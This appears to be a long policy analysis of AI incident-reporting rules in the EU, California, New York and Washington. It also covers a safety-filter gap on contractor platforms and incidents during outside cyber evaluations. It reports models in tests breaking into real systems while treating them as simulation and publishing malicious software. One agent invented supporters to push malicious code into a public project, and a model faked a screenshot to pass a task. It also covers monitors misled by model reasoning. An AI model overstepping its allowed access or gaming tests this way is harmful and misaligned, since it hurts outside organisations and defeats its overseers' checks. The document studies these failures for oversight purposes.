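The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the state laws, and OpenAI has signed the code. It is less clear whether harm during testing counts. Article 3(49) has no exception for tests, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. OpenAI could rely on this exclusion for its unreleased model, but its argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already offering that model in Europe. It is also unclear whether an unplanned attack on a real company turns a laboratory test into testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support wider coverage, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training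 run and call for providers to manage systemic risks throughout.

The act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, suggest that a provider's duties do not apply to a model it uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that ran an isolated experiment might meet these conditions. It would be harder for a developer that used an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products to meet them, and an agent that broke into another company's database might well affect people's rights.

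The Commission may soon have to settle some of these questions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the act's research exemption covered such tests. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The reporting duty already applied at the time of the break-in, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

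### The White House demand for notification

The US government has demanded much broader reporting, but with a much weaker legal basis. On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that notifying the government of incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. Anthropic had just disclosed that, during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been hacked.

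The officials told all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They set no minimum level of harm and made no exception for tests, but they did not define an incident or say whether a company had to report what its affiliates and contractors did. The visa applications would hardly count as a critical safety incident under state law, because they injured nobody and any deception was aimed at the State Department rather than Anthropic.

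The statement cites no statute or regulation and specifies no penalties. It calls notification a "critical national security obligation" and mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, which may be the accord that President Trump and six company leaders had signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The long extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, not reports to the government. An executive order in June had asked developers for early access to certain models, but this was also voluntary, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

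Officials' later statements also suggest that no binding rule existed. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, although one of its leaders, Emil Michael, was to build a reporting system. Two days later, its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* described an interview in which another leader, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. Such laws can make a company pay for harm, which is different from a general duty to report every incident to the White House.

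Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) described how the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain economic powers, to make some developers share safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His administration could try to use the same act, but the October statement does not mention it.

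A company that ignored the demand would therefore probably not break a federal reporting law, but it might still face consequences. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that a new Justice Department task force planned to use its legal tools as a deterrent and to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks. The companies have also voluntarily agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Their oversight committees are to meet by 31 January 2027.

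The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027, and a formal federal rule could also affect the states. California may let developers follow federal reporting standards instead of its own if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. Those standards don't have to require reports to California, so the state could receive less information. New York avoids this by requiring developers who follow the federal standards to send it copies of their reports.

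### Bills in Congress

Congress could supply the missing legal basis, and members have made three main proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Because the power covers development, the government could use it against a model that nobody outside the company can access.

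*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, describes the other two. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That approval would come too late to prevent an accident during earlier testing or internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see internal use directly, without waiting for a report. They would not automatically see work that a contractor did on its own premises. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would fit the Hugging Face break-in whether or not the models had deceived OpenAI.

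None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer might still have to file separate state and federal reports.

### Wider triggers and periodic reports

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more events but to have more time for most of them. Under their proposal, a developer would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. More generally, developers would have to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. Likely examples include unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify.

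They also want agencies to have the power to investigate. After the break-in, officials needed to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions OpenAI had given the models, how long it took to notice the problem and whether it had seen similar incidents. A short and plain statement would not have to include any of this information.

A broader trigger increases the risk of too many reports. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such surprise were reportable, developers might have to file thousands of reports, and a small state office could overlook the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation and drop types that are already well understood. This could work, but only if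 the agency has enough expert staff to keep the list current. Legislators may also be reluctant to delegate the decision, since California's legislators removed a similar power over the definition of a developer from an earlier version of SB 53.

When the Biden administration introduced its reporting requirement, industry groups also objected that government review would slow innovation, Axios reported. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and rapid reports only for the most severe. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a simple notice and explain later. Arnold and Llerena also cite an argument from METR and others that periodic reports remove the incentive to rush a risk assessment just before a release.

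Periodic reporting can delay warnings to victims, however. Anthropic's model submitted the first of the visa applications in May, but the company did not discover them until late September. If it had then held the information for its next quarterly report, the State Department might not have heard until the end of the year. A separate duty to warn affected organisations immediately would solve this problem, but SB 53 does not contain one.

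Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. An exact account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help attackers and reveal valuable research. Arnold and Llerena accept that the law needs clear confidentiality rules and suggest that companies could anonymise and combine their reports. But an official who doesn't know which company had an incident cannot ask that company how its sandbox failed. Combined figures would be enough to count routine cheating, but an event like the Hugging Face break-in would need a report that names the company and that officials keep confidential.

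Too much secrecy can also keep information from the officials best able to use it. SB 53 expressly lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but does not expressly let it share summaries of risks from internal use. New York's law allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions on sharing the summaries confusing, because assessments of internal use are among the most likely sources of information about national security risks, and states often lack the expertise and resources to act on those risks.

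## Are contractors and data-labelling vendors covered?

The state reporting laws can apply to a fatal accident at a contractor's office, as they can to one at a sister company. For anything less serious, coverage mostly depends on what the developer chooses to include. Anthropic left its contractors' platforms out of its February 2026 risk report, but included them in August and concluded that it had rated the earlier risk too low.

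### What contractors do

Developers pay people to show a model which answers are good. Typically, a worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the main model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Other contractors, called red-teamers, try to make the model produce something harmful, so the developer can train it to refuse or build a filter that blocks such output.

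Stanford CRFM lists such human annotation as one of five ways Anthropic acquires training data, along with web crawling, licensing, its own products and model-generated text. According to *Anthropic*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing (red-teaming) through outside platforms. A vendor usually recruits, vets and pays the workers, as employees or freelancers, so it knows who they are, while the developer may see little more than their user accounts.

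Developers have good reasons to let some of these workers use a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Developers often protect a publicly released model in two ways: they train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block the dangerous ones. If the classifier keeps blocking a red-teamer's conversations, the red-teamer can't learn how the model itself would have behaved. Raters also can't rate an answer that has been blocked. And contractors often work on models that the developer hasn't finished training to refuse.

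These reasons don't apply to everyone, though. Someone who compares poems or checks code doesn't need a model that will discuss pathogens without a filter.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors gave feedback. The Next Web, which reviewed the figures in Anthropic's August report, wrote that roughly 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 per person. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

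The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught. In Anthropic's words, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The company still had the raw transcripts, but with 133 million exchanges and no alerts, nobody had a reason to open any particular one. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, reviewers could have seen alerts from the contractors' platforms within days and asked why the conversations had gone ahead.

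The flag treated contractors like Anthropic's own staff, although outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", which seems to refer to the individuals or small groups with limited resources described in its threat model for known chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

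Anthropic had stricter rules for other people who used its models without the filters. Its February report listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among its protections against biological weapons, and the plan in an earlier Anthropic report on safeguards already included access controls. A biology laboratory that wanted an exemption therefore had to pass a check by Anthropic, while a labelling worker could get the same unfiltered access by passing a vendor's hiring process.

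### The review and its limits

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the old conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and most of the rest came from red-teaming.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
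| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Other people's red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

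The review is good evidence that contractors were not asking for help with biological weapons on a large scale, but weaker evidence that none of them did. Staff read fewer than one in ten of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if 34 of them had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 34 about one time in twenty. Anthropic itself also thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job to seek such help. A reader would have struggled to tell a malicious red-teamer's transcripts from an honest colleague's, since both would have been asking for dangerous information.

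The search also depended on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous material, and the press accounts give no error rate. They differ on which text it checked. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran it on every message people typed, whereas Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) described it as going through the full exchanges. If it checked only what people typed, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

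The argument about short conversations is also open to question. Anthropic thinks sustained help from a model is more dangerous than a single exchange. Mowshowitz agrees that this is likely but points out that someone building a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems, which one good answer could solve.

Anthropic wrote that the gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last a long time and happen on a large scale. He added that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there was a good chance they had bypassed them without having to trick them.

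### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

The February report was supposed to cover all of Anthropic's activities. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic didn't know at the time that the filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about nine months, and it later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk to low.

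The February rating relied on several protections for Anthropic's most capable models. Classifiers would block dangerous conversations, monitoring would catch some of those that got through, and Anthropic would vet anyone it exempted. On the contractors' platforms, the classifiers blocked nothing, their alerts reached no reviewer, and vendors did the vetting instead of Anthropic. The assessment had assumed that only a small, vetted group had unfiltered access, but once Anthropic took the platforms into account, it had to add tens of thousands of people with such access.

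The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought in February, and the review had found no clear misuse. The rating rose because it is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and an opportunity for misuse raises that likelihood even if nobody has yet taken it. The size of the change is hard to judge because "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions, as Mowshowitz remarked about the same report's rating for harm from models that act against their developer's intentions. That rating also rose from very low to low in August, but Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason.

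No state law would have required Anthropic to report the gap, because a missing filter is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to one. The February rating was wrong, but SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably covers it, since Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap at the time. Readers of the February report had no way to discover the problem. The report had a long section on safeguards against biological weapons, and its description of its scope gave no sign that a large group of users was missing.

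### Vendor workers who used models without permission

The August report disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that workers at its data-labelling vendors were using models they had not been assigned. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to do so. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology.

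Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He was less worried about weapons than about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model.

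The 90-minute response to the tip is reassuring, but the flaw had gone unnoticed for weeks until an outsider pointed it out. California would not have required a report, because the contractors gained access to the models but not the weights, and nobody was hurt. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, though a few workers using the wrong model may not have been serious enough to count.

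A security breach at a vendor can also put a developer at risk. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described a group that got into Mythos using information from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give AI feedback. The hackers allegedly took around four terabytes of data. The events resemble those in Anthropic's report, but nothing published so far shows that they are the same case.

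### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic said it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The day after the report came out, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals would include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Some developers have described using outside workers. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 GPT-4o system card that external red-teamers had tested versions of the model at different stages of safety training. Meta wrote in its 2023 Llama 2 paper that the more than 350 people who took part in red-teaming included contract workers and vendors. Neither statement covers who vetted these people, or whether ordinary raters also worked without filters. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the hack, so at least one large developer has treated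 a vendor's security failure as serious enough to stop work.

Rivals' lack of similar disclosures doesn't show whether they had the same problem. Some may use only filtered models for labelling, or have fewer contractors. But Anthropic also appeared to have no problem in February, before it had checked. A reader comparing the companies' reports in August would have found the most alarming facts about Anthropic, which had investigated most thoroughly.

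### Can a contractor safely raise the alarm?

SB 53 does little to protect a worker at a labelling vendor, or any other contractor, who reports, for example, that a model answers pathogen questions that the public version refuses.

An earlier draft, which was before the California Legislature in July 2025, would have gone further. It had one protection for a developer's employees and another for organisations that supplied goods or services related to "the assessment, management, or addressing of catastrophic risk", and for those organisations' employees. A developer could not have used a contract or policy to stop them from going to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. A vendor that supplied red-teamers for biological-weapons risks would very probably have qualified, but one that supplied people to rate poems probably would not have, even if its workers came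 across something dangerous.

The enacted law dropped the protection for suppliers. It protects only a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A vendor's red-teamer may do that work but is normally self-employed or employed by the vendor, not the developer. An ordinary rater neither does that work nor is employed by the developer. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic dangers, but they only have to open it to covered employees. They may choose to open it to contractors as well.

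California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap, because it bars employers, including vendors, from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But many labelling workers are freelancers or live outside California, and a missing filter may not break any law. A developer unhappy with a report could also ask the vendor to take the worker off the project, and the worker might find it hard to prove why.

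European law is broader. The EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the directive protects people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A labelling worker in Ireland could therefore be protected for reporting a developer's suspected breach even if a colleague doing the same job in California was not.

The argument for leaving contractors out is that they see only a small part of a developer's work. A rater who gets a disturbing answer can't tell whether the developer has turned off a filter on purpose for a test, and 50,000 people with a legal right to report could produce many false alarms. The draft partly dealt with this by limiting protection to suppliers whose work concerned catastrophic risk. It also required reports to go to officials or the developer, not the press. By keeping that limit, legislators could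 still have protected the workers best placed to notice a problem with dangerous biology.

### Should vendors report for themselves?

SB 53 gives labelling vendors no reporting duties, because they don't train frontier models. A developer can share a model with them for development without publishing a report, just as it can with a sister laboratory. The vendors' work might appear only in the developer's confidential summaries. A separate duty on vendors would avoid the uncertainty about whether their work is reported at all.

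Vendors also have information that developers lack, such as hiring records and how carefully each worker was screened. A vendor that serves several developers might notice the same person seeking access to unfiltered models on project after project, which no single developer could see. Vendors have a motive to hide problems from their clients, since they can lose business as Mercor did after its breach, when it lost major clients including Meta. Hiding a problem is harder if the vendor must report to a government.

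But vendors could not have reported the filter gap, because the flag was in Anthropic's software, Anthropic had the transcripts, and a vendor would not have known which classifiers were supposed to be running. At most, a vendor could have reported that it had not screened its workers for people who might want to build weapons, and it may not have known that it needed to. A vendor might have heard about the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from its workers, but only Anthropic could tell which models they had used and what they had asked.

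Reports from vendors would therefore be useful for hiring, screening and security breaches, but a developer's report would still have to cover what contractors can do with its models. Developers can get much of the vendor information without a new law by adding a flow-down clause to a vendor's contract that requires it to screen workers to a set standard and report any breach within, say, a day. But the vendor would be reporting to a client that may not want the news to go further, and the public would still depend on that client to disclose it. Anthropic, for example, took until August to publish what it had fixed in April.

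## Who reports when an outside evaluator's test goes wrong?

External evaluators, like labelling workers, often work with models that lack their normal safeguards. Many also run tests on their own computers and publish their own findings, so when a test harms an outsider, the evaluator may find out before the developer does. In the summer of 2026, AI models acted against real targets during tests by Irregular, a security company, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Like labelling vendors, neither evaluator had a duty to report under California's law.

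### Who runs the test and keeps the records

Some evaluators are businesses that developers pay. Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which models try to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used its tests. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job usually involves thousands of simulations or more and takes 48 to 72 hours. Irregular designs the environment, but Anthropic had its own transcripts of the tests, which record what the model wrote and did. Irregular published its account only after its customers had published theirs, and said it waited out of respect for their processes.

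Nonprofits such as METR negotiate access with developers. METR runs its own tests and reviews developers' documents. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR published one review of the February version and another of a revision it received in March, with an appendix on the differences.

METR can also disagree in public. In its May review of the February risk report's section on automated research, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have convinced it that the catastrophic risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR says the companies in its report on AI agents could hold back confidential evidence but had no editorial control.

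A government institute can be even more independent. AISI ran its test in its own research environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's staff noticed the problem, searched the transcripts and published the results.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, on its systems and often with its staff. They may see far more than other evaluators, but the developer keeps the records and can ask for redactions.

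| Evaluator | Who controls the test environment | Who holds the transcripts | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid company, such as Irregular | Mostly the evaluator | The evaluator and the developer may each hold some | Depends on the contract; Irregular let its customers go first |
| Nonprofit with negotiated access, such as METR | The nonprofit, for its own tests | The nonprofit, plus whatever the developer shares | The nonprofit, with limits on confidential evidence |
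| Government institute, such as AISI | The institute | The institute | The institute |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer | The evaluator, after the developer has asked for redactions |

Agreements with outside evaluators vary. In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, listed several possible arrangements for evaluators' findings. Under the least restrictive, evaluators could publish without the company's approval once the model was released. Under another, the company reviewed the report and then published it itself.

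### The incidents at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents at Irregular by the next day. It notified Irregular on 27 July, tried to reach the three affected organisations, and published the report on 30 July.

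Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The models gained unauthorised access to real systems, mostly while treating them as part of the exercise. In the incident Anthropic considered most harmful, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

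Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that both could have checked the environment before the tests or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. The two organisations it managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either, so they would probably not have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

It is still unclear how the misunderstanding arose. Anthropic's July report does not explain what each side believed about internet access. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the cause as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. Both descriptions could be true, but the second puts more of the fault on Irregular. If the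 duty to report depended on who was at fault, the two companies could have argued about that for weeks before anyone filed a report.

Anthropic did not wait to settle the question. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic's discovery also seems to have helped its competitors. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from the same testing environment and broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 4 August. Meta disclosed a third case, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

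#### How many incidents were there?

Irregular argued that the companies' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name turned out to match a real website. But Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular gave no total but put the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That is consistent with Anthropic's July figure of six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

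Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right for reporting purposes, because each affected organisation needs its own warning, even if one repair fixes the fault for all of them. Counting incidents by cause would also hide how far the harm had spread.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

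In July, Anthropic reviewed the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To publish quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

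The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic had failed to notice those for about three months, and it failed to notice the January case for about seven. It may have found the January case sooner because it was preparing to hand its records to an outsider.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many from other evaluations and training environments. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

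This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but finding four known cases is a small test of a search method. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The initial scan could also have missed a transcript with unusual signs of internet access. Anthropic reported only on cases at least as serious as the four, so there may have been milder ones.

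Using Claude as the reviewer also carries the risk that a model's reasoning will mislead it. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the incident with the malicious software because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. The wide search did find that incident, but another transcript might have misled it.

#### A different explanation in September

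Anthropic also changed its explanation for the models' behavior. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). By September it had found two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said it believed.

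Anthropic reached this view by rerunning models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence in front of them and examining their internal activity. Irregular had written in August that it did not think the case with the matching name revealed anything notable about any particular model. Anthropic's later findings on that case were mixed. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. An early report is useful for warning victims and stopping other tests, but later investigation may change its explanation of a model's behaviour.

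METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. An eight-week investigation starting on 9 September would have ended in early November. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but no report on the incidents. METR may have needed more time. In an earlier proposal for such investigations, as described by The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months and suggested publishing basic facts sooner.

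### The UK institute's test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The AISI report describes 122 runs across seven models, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI's account gives the same total and the same two actions for its model.

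AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Nobody had told the models not to use the internet against outsiders. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

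The figures can't support a general rate of bad behaviour. Ten out of 122 is about 8 percent, but most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, but AISI noted that agents overstepped in other runs even with correct instructions.

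AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after detecting it, and published its report the next day. If the incident had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline would have started only on 3 August.

Anthropic mentioned the incident in its post of 31 August, but explicitly excluded it from its September assessment and promised to assess it separately. Infosecurity Magazine later credited Anthropic with reporting four cases of unauthorised access, all from the company's own review. A reader who assumed those were the only cases would have missed the 17 actions in AISI's test. The search of 481 million transcripts doesn't seem to have covered that test either, since the records Anthropic listed were mainly its own.

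Assessing the AISI case separately was reasonable because the model's internet access was intentional and Anthropic had not yet studied those transcripts in depth. Anthropic also disclosed the exclusion, unlike the gap in its February risk report.

### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published in its 31 August post.

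Tests should by default run in a sandbox with no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet. Irregular's prompts had instead told the model that it had no access. A monitor should watch each run and, if the model goes outside the permitted scope, alert a person and end the exercise.

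These practices directly address what went wrong at Irregular. They would also have changed AISI's test, because Anthropic now agrees to internet access for unreleased models only after it and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

The published practices do not require anyone to report incidents. The monitor must alert a person, but that person need not tell Anthropic, the organisation under attack or any government. Private contracts may require such reports. If they don't, an evaluator could follow every published practice and stop a dangerous run without reporting it.

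OpenAI recognised this gap in its 4 August post and promised to review its outside testing and set clearer processes for notifying it of incidents. It later said it would give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts and other evidence. Without such an agreement, an evaluator that tests several developers' models may not know what it can tell one client about a problem it found while working for another.

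### Evaluators inside the company

The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test its system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

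In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that these organisations could see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, depending on the assessment.

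Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unlike METR and Redwood in the summer, Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

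The rules for conversations with staff are tighter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a model attacked an outside company during a test. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can then publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so the public might learn that something was missing without learning about the attack.

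Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

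The other three agreements are also narrow. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favour of its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to criticise a company that might one day buy it.

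According to Mowshowitz, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He added that three former OpenAI safety researchers thought the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

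Companies have a reason for some of these limits. The Straits Times noted that an evaluator who works inside several developers could carry valuable research from one to another. That is a good argument for controlling devices and redacting technical details, but a weaker one for restricting the basic facts of an accident, such as its date and who was affected, because those facts would seldom help a competitor.

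### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, to refer to AI broadly. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. A board committee should oversee all of this and receive the auditor's reports.

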